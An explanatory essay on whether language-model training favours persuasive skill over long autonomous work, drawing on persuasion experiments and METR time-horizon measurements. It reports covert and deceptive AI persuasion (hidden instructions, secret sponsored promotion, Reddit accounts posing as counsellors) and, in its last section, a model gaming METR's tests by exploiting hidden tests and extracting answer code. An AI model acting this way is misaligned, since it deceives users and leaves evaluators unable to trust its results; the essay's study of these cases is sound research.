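# Why language model training favors persuasive skill over autonomous competence

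## What is the claim, and how are language models trained?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. So do agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by issuing commands and reading the results. Researchers test whether talking with a chatbot changes what people think, and how much work an agent can finish without help.

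According to one account, language models became good at changing people's minds while they were still poor at long independent work, and the way developers train them is the reason. Someone could accept the first claim and still doubt the second, because persuasion might be easier than long independent work for any machine, however developers trained it.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, illustrates the unevenness. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists an experiment with 2,190 people in which three exchanges with a version of GPT-4 lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 percentage points, an effect still present two months later. Yet *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) estimates that GPT-4, working alone, succeeded only about half the time on software tasks that take a professional roughly four minutes. The two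 results have no common unit, so they can't be used to measure the gap between persuasive skill and autonomous competence, but they help explain why people thought there was one.

### Persuasion and its neighbors

Bengio and colleagues define persuasion as influence that uses communication to change someone's beliefs, without force or coercion. It includes rational argument, emotional appeals and appeals to authority. Their glossary distinguishes persuasion from three similar concepts. Deception systematically induces false beliefs in pursuit of some goal. Manipulation changes a person's beliefs or behavior without their full awareness or understanding. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or validate its users, even when that means giving them inaccurate or harmful information.

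Suppose a driver opposes a charge for entering the city center. A chatbot that changes the driver's mind with accurate traffic figures has persuaded the driver. If it invented the figures, it has also deceived the driver. If it tells the driver that opposing the charge is sensible, it has pleased the driver without changing their mind. The difference between pleasing and persuading matters for any argument about training, because a common training method rewards answers that people like, and people can like an answer that doesn't change their opinions.

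The survey *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) suggests that there may often be no clear line between honest argument and manipulation, using the example of a persuader who mentions only the true facts that help their case. Researchers therefore tend to use "persuasion" for any mixture of honest and manipulative means. *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) distinguishes a further capability, relationship-seeking, which concerns the attachments that people form to a chatbot.

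Persuasion experiments usually measure the persuasive effect. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used a typical design. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader, which typically lasted about 14 minutes and six turns, and afterwards they rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with a chatbot about something neutral, because ratings can drift for reasons unrelated to the arguments, such as being asked twice. The persuasive effect is the difference in average agreement afterwards between the people who talked to a persuader and the control group. If the first group ends at 58 and the control group at 50, the effect is 8 points.

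This measures the opinion a person states a few minutes after a chat. Finding out whether that opinion lasts, or changes what the person does, requires a separate test.

### Agents and long tasks

An agent is a language model that uses tools to take a series of actions, such as editing a file or sending an email, and receives the result of each action before generating the next. Autonomous competence is the ability to finish a long task correctly without human help.

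*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls a task long-horizon when the outcome depends on keeping track of the current state, maintaining dependencies, or recovering over repeated interactions. Counting steps would miss what mattered in one run the paper describes, where an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes. The only two that changed anything outside the conversation were renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person. Step counts also grow with failure, since an agent that keeps making mistakes can turn a job of twenty operations into one of eighty.

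The most widely used yardstick comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and it counts human time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the group pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs an agent on the same tasks, six times each, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. In symbols, the curve is

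p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. For an 80% chance, (t/h)^b has to equal one quarter, so if b is 1, the 80% horizon is only a quarter of the 50% horizon. Real agents show a drop of this general size: *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) describes 80% horizons as several times shorter than 50% horizons.

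A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average, and results vary between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. A thousand separate one-hour math problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them side by side. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

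Time horizon also measures something narrower than autonomous competence. METR's tasks are mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity problems with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier work. So a long horizon is good evidence that an agent can do tidy software tasks, but weaker evidence that it can, say, run a small business for a month.

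### What each stage of training rewards

A language model is a neural network that uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn input text into a prediction. Training changes the weights a little at a time to make the outputs developers want more likely. It happens in stages, and each stage has a different standard for a good output.

Pretraining comes first and uses the most computing power. The model receives text from across the internet, cut into words and pieces of words called tokens, and at each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its penalty is −ln p. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized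 chips. The penalty does not depend on whether a passage is true or has ever convinced a reader, so it is calculated the same way for an advertisement and a physics textbook. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing documents but not yet a good assistant.

Everything after pretraining is called post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model is trained on prompts paired with answers that the developers chose as good examples. The penalty can be the same as in pretraining, but the text to predict is now the chosen answer, so the model lowers its penalty by imitating that answer. People can write the answers, or a stronger model can supply them, which is called distillation. For agents, the examples can be action traces, which are step-by-step records of someone doing a task, including each observation, action, mistake and correction. In all these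 cases, the model copies the examples and does not learn what would have happened if it had done something else.

Preference optimization drops the example answer. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use many such choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score. The usual assumption is that a person will prefer answer A to answer B with probability

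1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being the one a rater prefers, and a two-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 88%. The developers then adjust the language model so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. The reward is a prediction of a person's opinion of an answer. Developers don't usually ask raters whether an answer changed their minds, but a developer who wanted a persuasive model could train a reward model on that question.

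In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a program replaces the human judge. The model attempts a task, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests, and earns a reward when the program marks the result correct. A model working as an agent also sees what each of its actions did. Software suits this kind of training because developers can easily copy a test environment, run thousands of attempts in parallel, and reset and replay them, as *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* describes. The method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review.

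Of these stages, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is the one that most directly rewards a model for the outcome of a long series of its own actions. It is also a late arrival as a major source of progress. Bengio and colleagues report that earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more pretraining, and that since January 2025 they have increasingly come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. (After all this, a model still needs extra software, often called scaffolding, to give it tools and let it plan and act.)

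### Where the argument comes from

The argument dates from a time when pretraining made up nearly all of a language model's training. In November 2020 the leading language model was GPT-3, which could write a plausible short news article but could not in practice do a job by itself. That month, in *Persuasion Tools*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) asked whether AI could become dangerously good at influencing people without becoming a general-purpose agent.

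The post describes six kinds of tool. Some already existed in weak form, such as software that analyzes audiences and feeds that select what people read. Others were more speculative, such as chatbots retrained to argue for a conclusion and coaches that follow a conversation and advise a human persuader. The last two are drugs that make people suggestible and "Imperius curses", inputs that force the target to comply, which Kokotajlo expected might work on AI systems but presumably not on people. Almost none of these tools require a machine that makes long plans. Kokotajlo wrote that persuasion is "not an AGI-complete problem", meaning that getting good at it doesn't require artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human intellectual abilities.

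Some of Kokotajlo's reasons were already about training. Language modeling seemed to be progressing faster than the rest of AI. It had made things like a user's ideology easy to measure, and developers can train a system toward whatever they can measure. A persuasion tool could also learn constantly from an entire population, whereas past propagandists had only noisy, delayed signals. Kokotajlo labeled the post speculation, though, and expected progress in persuasion to be gradual and not massive.

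Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, made the more specific case in the 2021 post *Risks from AI persuasion*. The post draws heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman, though Barnes warned that it did not necessarily represent his views. Its central claim is that persuasion is the kind of task machine learning does well, for reasons that do not apply to long-range planning.

One reason is that a persuasive interaction lasts only minutes or hours, so a limited number of choices could have earned the reward. Barnes argued that even learning from a reward based on the person's opinions several days later is much easier than learning to act in the world over days to years. Feedback is also plentiful. A company can show different advertisements to different people and compare the results, or pay people to chat with a model and report their views, which Barnes thought affordable on a very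 large scale. A model can also start by imitating skilled humans, so it does not have to discover competent persuasion by trial and error.

Barnes also guessed that persuasion consists mostly of standard tactics, rhetorical flourish, and faked empathy and group loyalty, with little need for careful and consistent argument. This guess has held up less well than the rest of the claim, at least for political conversations in text, where Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI advantage to the amount of information that models supply. The rest of the claim doesn't depend on the guess, because the horizon and the feedback are just as favorable if models persuade people with facts.

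The post puts numbers on the idea. Barnes estimated the chance that each of three systems would be technically possible at least a year before "long-horizon strategic planning", given something like $100 million of effort beyond general progress in machine learning:

- Highly competent persuasion, 15%. A person talks to a charismatic AI avatar, knowing that it may be lying. About half the time, the person comes away trusting it above other sources of information for at least the next few days.
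- A companion bot, 30%. After some months, about half of users have formed an emotional bond with it, and it affects their opinions about as much as a charismatic and opinionated partner would.
- An assistant bot, 30%. It is so reliable on everyday matters that about half of users turn to it for advice on questions they cannot check, and let it filter what they read.

Barnes called these "very made-up numbers" and expected them to change a lot with more thought. All of them are well below one half, so Barnes, whose post gave the training argument its clearest form, was treating persuasion coming first by a comfortable margin as a possibility serious enough to prepare for, not predicting it. The thresholds are also demanding. Persuasion experiments that move average agreement by 8 points in a quarter of an hour do not show that the forecast came true, because that is much easier than becoming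 the source somebody trusts above all others.

Barnes also listed reasons for doubt. Being easy to manipulate would have put human ancestors at a disadvantage, so evolution should have left few easy ways to manipulate people. Political canvassing seemed to have small effects, and only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. Another doubt directly concerns the training argument. The plentiful feedback records what people say right after a conversation, which may not be what they believe, and data on lasting changes of mind are harder to collect. Training on this feedback might then produce a model that is very good at getting people to say they agree, whether or not they do.

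Both persuasive skill and autonomous competence have since risen steeply. Early AI systems were on average no more persuasive than human communicators, but by 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues found that leading systems were more persuasive than champion debaters in text conversations. GPT-4's time horizon was about four minutes, and by 2026 the best measured horizons exceeded ten hours, according to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*.

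An explanation of the early gap therefore also has to fit the speed at which agents improved afterwards. The candidates are not exclusive:

- The text that models learn from is full of finished arguments and contains few records of people working through a long job.
- Predicting text may teach a model how readers react, and with it some theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know, believe and want.
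- Training on human approval may reward wording that sways people along with wording that pleases them.
- Judging a persuasive message costs much less than judging a long piece of work.
- One small error can spoil a long task, while a persuasive message usually survives it.
- Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often find hard what people find easy and the reverse, may extend from robots to language models.
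- Researchers may have compared models with ordinary people at persuasion and with trained professionals at software, in which case part of the gap lies in the human baseline, the people whose performance serves as the comparison.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can be used to test the training explanation. If agents lagged because the early stages of training never rewarded finished work, they should have improved faster on tasks that a program can grade than on tasks that need a person's judgment.

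## How persuasive are language models, and what makes them so?

Earlier experiments mostly compared chatbots with ordinary people recruited online, so they couldn't show how models compare with people who persuade professionally or competitively. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. They registered their plans before collecting data, which makes it harder to choose a favorable analysis afterwards.

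### Models against practiced persuaders

Three of the experiments measured how much persuasion changed participants' opinions about British policy proposals, using the design described earlier. Participants did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI system. Conversations lasted two to ten turns, and participants could leave after the second. To prevent people from submitting AI-written text, the platform blocked copying and pasting, and human persuaders couldn't type until their partner had replied. The AI systems were versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. They were instructed to persuade by supplying information, which *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had found to be the most effective strategy.

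| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI moved opinions by about 13 points, so the debaters had roughly two-thirds as much effect. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

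The researchers recruited skilled persuaders and gave them a good deal of help. The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 online workers, who competed in four rounds over three weeks. Every debater had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose which proposals everyone would argue about and spent about eight paid hours researching them. They could win up to £1,000, and they earned a bonus for each conversation, which was larger the more persuasive they were relative to AI. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, and received £140 an hour.

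The researchers also estimated each human persuader's effect in the first two experiments, in case the average hid a few exceptional individuals. The largest effect was 9.9 points, four points below AI's. Their method pulls extreme individual results toward the group average, which could have hidden an exceptional persuader. But without that adjustment, only 3 of 318 estimates were significantly above AI's, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance alone. AI also led on all ten policy proposals, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among people who initially disagreed, though people who already agreed had less room to increase their agreement.

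### Small donations and fading opinions

The fourth experiment measured donations to charity. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children, and had them compete with Claude Opus 4.6. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

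The canvassers were familiar with the cause, so a poor choice of cause probably doesn't explain the result. But Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that giving away a fraction of a pound may be weak evidence of how people make real donations. Someone deciding whether to set up a monthly payment has more to lose, and more reason to refuse, than someone dividing up a bonus they have just received.

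The changes in opinion mostly faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants from the three opinion experiments rated the proposals again. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

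Barnes had worried that a model trained on immediate reactions might only get people to say they agree. The small effect that survived is some evidence that not all of the agreement was politeness, because a participant who was only being polite has little reason to give the same answer months later. The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance, however. Because most of the effect faded, the 13-point figure describes the minutes after a conversation, and a campaign hoping to change votes would need to hold its conversations close to election day or repeat them.

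### Speed, length and facts

The elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write each reply, which averaged 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close this gap by changing the conditions for both the debaters and the AI.

They first coached 43 of the debaters over two four-hour sessions. The debaters could argue with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see how far each of their own past conversations had moved the other person. At any point in an old transcript, they could also see what AI would have written instead. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims, but their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. When the researchers compared each group only with AI conversations from the same experiment, AI's lead was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after.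 (The 4.6 points in the table come from an analysis that pools AI conversations across experiments.)

The researchers then made AI wait about 92 seconds before each reply and aim for an average of 51 words. Models are bad at hitting a word count when asked, so the researchers reset the target each day to correct the running average. For example, a model that had averaged 57 words halfway through the experiment would have to aim for 45 from then on. Under these limits, AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

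Participants' ratings of their partner suggest that the limits mostly took away information. Ratings for strength of argument and for how much the participant had learned each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Ratings for feeling understood and for enjoyment fell by about half as much, and participants rated the constrained version as more human. The ordinary version's advantage didn't come from longer conversations, since people talked with the constrained version for as many turns.

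To measure that information, the researchers used software to extract every fact-checkable claim and check it against the web. The ordinary AI made about 37 such claims per conversation, and the constrained version made about 12. The proposed explanation is that people are persuaded more when they receive more facts, and a model can put far more facts into a 14-minute conversation than a person can. On this account, the model can do so because it has a great deal of relevant knowledge on almost any topic and can turn it into readable text almost instantly.

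Human persuaders reported relying more on stories, shared values or careful listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, and AI outperformed them by 6.0 points.

### What the number of claims can explain

Persuasive effect rose with claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims per conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the two across 13 conditions, each a group of conversations, such as all those held by random laypeople or all those held by one AI model in one experiment. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of the claim count accounted for 89% of the variation in effect between conditions (R² = 0.89). This fit implies diminishing returns, since going from 10 claims to 20 adds as much persuasive effect as going from 20 to 40.

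The link between making more claims and being more persuasive held among the human groups alone and among the AI systems alone, so it isn't just a result of AI doing more of both than humans. When the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the remaining difference between AI and human persuaders was too small to distinguish from zero.

Still, this is a correlation between 13 averages, so the 89% describes differences between groups, not why one person changes their mind and another doesn't. The researchers also didn't assign claims at random, and a model that makes more claims may also choose better ones or explain them more clearly. The speed-and-length limits were randomly assigned, which makes them stronger evidence of a cause, but they changed the delay, the length and the number of claims all at once.

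The explanation doesn't account well for why the coached debaters did at least as well as the constrained AI while making fewer claims. The 54% increase after coaching was 1.6 extra claims per conversation, which implies that the debaters went from about three claims to between four and five, while the constrained AI made about 12. Either the debaters made up for the difference in some other way, or counting claims misses part of what makes an argument informative.

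The number of accurate claims predicted persuasive effect less well (R squared of 0.75) than the total number of claims did. That gap alone is weak evidence that accuracy mattered little, since it comes from 13 data points and the two counts are bound to overlap. Stronger evidence is that participants apparently couldn't tell which claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' feeling that their partner had lied or made things up, and false claims were as strongly associated as true ones with a sense of having learned something.

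*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, November 2026), from the team behind the earlier GPT-4 experiment on conspiracy theories, provides a more direct test. Participants named a conspiracy theory they believed, and a model then argued against it. The experiment changed one feature of the conversation at a time. In the standard version, belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. When the model had to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. It used analogies, stories and sympathy instead, which were evidently not as effective. Neither warning participants that the AI would try to change their minds nor presenting the exchange as a debate made a detectable difference.

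So facts and arguments cause at least much of the effect, though the instruction removed several things at once, including sources, specific details and logical rebuttals. It is less clear whether more facts are more persuasive than fewer. A version with instructions to be brief used half the words and about a third fewer claims (17.7 per conversation, down from 26.2), and belief still fell by 13.8 points, with no sign of a weaker effect.

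This looks like a problem for claim density, but the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points. The speed-and-length limits give a rough idea of what to expect. There, a fall from 37 claims to 12 went with a loss of 4.2 points. If the effect follows the logarithm of the claim count, and conspiracy beliefs behave like policy opinions, the brief version should have lost about

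4.2 × ln(26.2/17.7) / ln(37/12) ≈ 1.5 points

which is far too little for the experiment to pick up. The result is compatible with claim density, and also with the suggestion by Costello and colleagues that what matters is finding the right counterevidence. A persuader who makes more claims has more chances to hit on the one that this particular listener finds convincing, so the two ideas may not be far apart.

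In a second experiment, a single message tailored to the participant's belief lowered that belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation and 1.4 for a chat about an unrelated subject. Most of the effect therefore needed no back-and-forth. A model can write such a message in one go, whereas a long agent task requires it to keep track of what happens after each step.

However, facts are less useful for getting people to act than for changing their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* that conversations with models raised the share of people in Britain who signed real petitions, using their own name and email address, by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. But the conditions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the correlation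 between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type. Instructing models to supply information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

This is probably because the two outcomes involve different people. Opinions moved mostly among participants who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who did. Somebody who already agrees doesn't need another fact, and may just need a nudge to act. So for the donation experiment, the researchers told Claude to explain what a gift would achieve. Claim density explains how models change opinions well, but it is a poor explanation of how they get people to act.

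### Outside a paid conversation

Unlike all these experiments, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) did not guarantee that the attempt at persuasion took place. The researchers built a chatbot with web search, voice and file uploads, and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they divided the users at random. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income (regular, unconditional payments to everyone). The others used the same chatbot without those instructions, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation on the topic.

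Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread), while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. Velez and colleagues estimate that if the policy had been on a ballot, the stealth persuasion would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

Much of the difference arose because the model had few chances to mention basic income. The hidden instructions allowed one or two sentences on it, at most once per conversation, where the subject fitted naturally. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen a mention. The researchers then gave all users an economics news story and some suggested conversation topics, but 40% of the group still never saw one. They had picked basic income partly because it comes up easily when people talk about jobs or money, whereas only 0.04% of conversations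 were about abortion.

But the arguments also had little effect on the people who saw them. The hidden instructions raised the share of users who received at least one such argument by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected only those users, the effect on them was 0.034 divided by 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The passages naming the policy typically totaled 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat, which left little room for the facts that seem to make models persuasive elsewhere.

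The comparison is somewhat biased against the stealth version, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect right after it ended, while many users had seen the hidden arguments weeks before the final survey. Among users who had a suitable opening in the day before it, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 standard deviations, about two-fifths of the open conversation's, although these users were not a random group. A company could also have pushed harder or trained a model specifically to persuade, but that would have been risky, because even this mild version made users slightly more likely to feel that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

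Hidden persuasion can work when the user has already raised the subject. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a large catalog in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. With an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of readers picked one. With a chatbot that promoted sponsored books and hid that it was doing so, 40.7% did, and only about one reader in seven reported noticing any bias. A chatbot with no instructions to hide its promotion reached 61.2%, so concealment reduced persuasion here too. The stakes were low, since most readers gave up their chosen book when offered a dollar for it. Still, these readers had come to choose a book, so the chatbot could promote one in every conversation, while the political chatbot had to wait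 for a relevant subject to come up.

There is less evidence from actual campaigns, but it also suggests that getting people's attention is the hard part. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a campaign in the 2026 US midterms that used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% of the people it targeted replied, and a chatbot that moves opinion by 13 points per conversation achieves very little if hardly anyone will talk to it. Tadepalli also points out that Republicans paid for about 90% of AI-generated advertising and then did worse than the polls predicted. This is weaker evidence than the reply rate, because the experiments measured the effect of conversations, not advertisements, and an election result has many causes.

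The need to get people's attention also limits how much money a campaign can save, because language models have made the conversation itself very cheap but reaching voters is still expensive. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model, compared with $100 by traditional methods.

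Linch describes a case outside the laboratory in which researchers in Zurich covertly ran GPT-4o accounts on a Reddit forum where people post their opinions and invite others to change them. The accounts changed people's minds more successfully than about 98% of the forum's users. Some of the accounts posed as people with relevant experience, such as a trauma counselor, so the result reflects deception as well as skill at argument.

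Linch judges that, overall, current AI is between an average person and an average professional at persuasion. This covers a much broader set of abilities than the comparison with debaters and canvassers, including capturing attention, building relationships and shaping what a whole society talks about, so it doesn't necessarily contradict that result. It is also an impression based on how little influence is visible in the world, and effective influence might be hard to see.

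The experiments show that leading models are skilled at sustained, open argument in text with a willing listener, and they beat every group of people that Hackenburg and colleagues tested at it. Nobody has shown that they would also win face to face, against a friend or doctor whom the listener already trusts, or when the listener has a lot at stake. It is also unknown whether the effects of many conversations over months would add up, or whether each effect would fade like the first.

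Models are best at persuasion that fits into fifteen minutes or even a single message. Running an influence campaign also takes autonomous competence, because it is a long task that involves finding an audience, earning its trust and adjusting the plan over weeks.

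## How much can language models accomplish on their own?

In March 2025, the best agents could not reliably handle even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as remote executive assistance, according to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They often seemed to have the knowledge and skill for each step, but they struggled to carry out many steps in sequence. Twenty months later, leading agents could complete some software tasks that take a person about a working week. METR's time horizons are the most continuous record of this progress.

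### From minutes to a working day

The table shows 50% time horizons, measured in human working time. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and the others come from METR's January 2026 revision, *Time Horizon 1.1*.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
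| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

METR originally estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. The estimate rose by 55% in January 2026, mainly because METR expanded its test from 170 tasks to 228 and revised some of the old ones. The same changes lowered the estimate for this version of GPT-4 by 35%. A single horizon estimate is therefore rough, even before a model reaches the longest tasks.

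Between 2019 and 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months. Growth was faster towards the end of that period. With the revised tasks, METR calculates a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, also found that progress accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics.

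The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long each task takes a person. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't change how fast they double. The choice of tasks affects the doubling time more, since METR's older collection gave 165 days for the period since 2023, rather than 131.

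The time a task takes a person is also an uneven measure of how difficult it is for agents. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reports that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take a person two minutes and tasks that take 30, and rises steadily after that. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon of about four minutes makes it look further from half-hour tasks than it was. This effect can't account for the growth since early 2025, which happened at horizons above 30 minutes.

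When GPT-5 came out, tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, only five minutes longer than the previous best. Part of the gap between 50% and 80% horizons may come from the curve that METR fits. METR (2026) explained in a March note that results on very easy tasks strongly influence the curve and tend to make it too flat, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% one. For recent models, other reasonable curves shorten the 50% horizon by up to 35% and lengthen the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

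### Running out of hard tasks

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, after the estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra, who by then worked at METR, thought the prediction was much too low. But Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally, because METR had too few very long tasks to tell the strongest models apart. The estimate also fell by 40% when METR left out the tasks that are publicly available online, which make up about 15% of its collection.

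On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model from the same developer, Anthropic. It also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Beyond that point, the test could show that a model did well on nearly all of those tasks, but not how far its abilities extended past them.

In November, METR extended the test with tasks that would take people far longer and some more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes reporting by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This is consistent with the earlier numbers, since at that rate a 12-hour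 horizon in February 2026 would have grown to a 40-hour week by August.

The human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates, so the figure of "a working week" is partly an estimate too. Still, progress has been quick even by METR's early expectations. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) extrapolated that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will go from a working week to a working month in seven or eight months, although only at a 50% success rate and on the kind of task METR can score.

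### One model with three horizons

METR got three very different results when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, because the model cheated so often. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In some cases, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

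METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure. Scored that way, GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of about 11 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes would have put the horizon above 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 hours to 11,400, which is more than five years of full-time work.

The estimates are so far apart because only a few tasks are long enough to show where a strong model starts to fail. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of these tasks. The scoring rule therefore largely determined whether the fitted curve dropped at around ten hours or stayed high across the whole range METR can test.

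The 11-hour estimate is the closest of the three to what a user would get, since someone who gives an agent a job wants it done as asked. It may underestimate the model's ability, because a model that takes a forbidden shortcut might also have been able to do the work properly. The 270-hour estimate counts work that the model did not do. METR considers none of the three robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models. It also warned that prompts and a task's exact wording can affect how often a model cheats.

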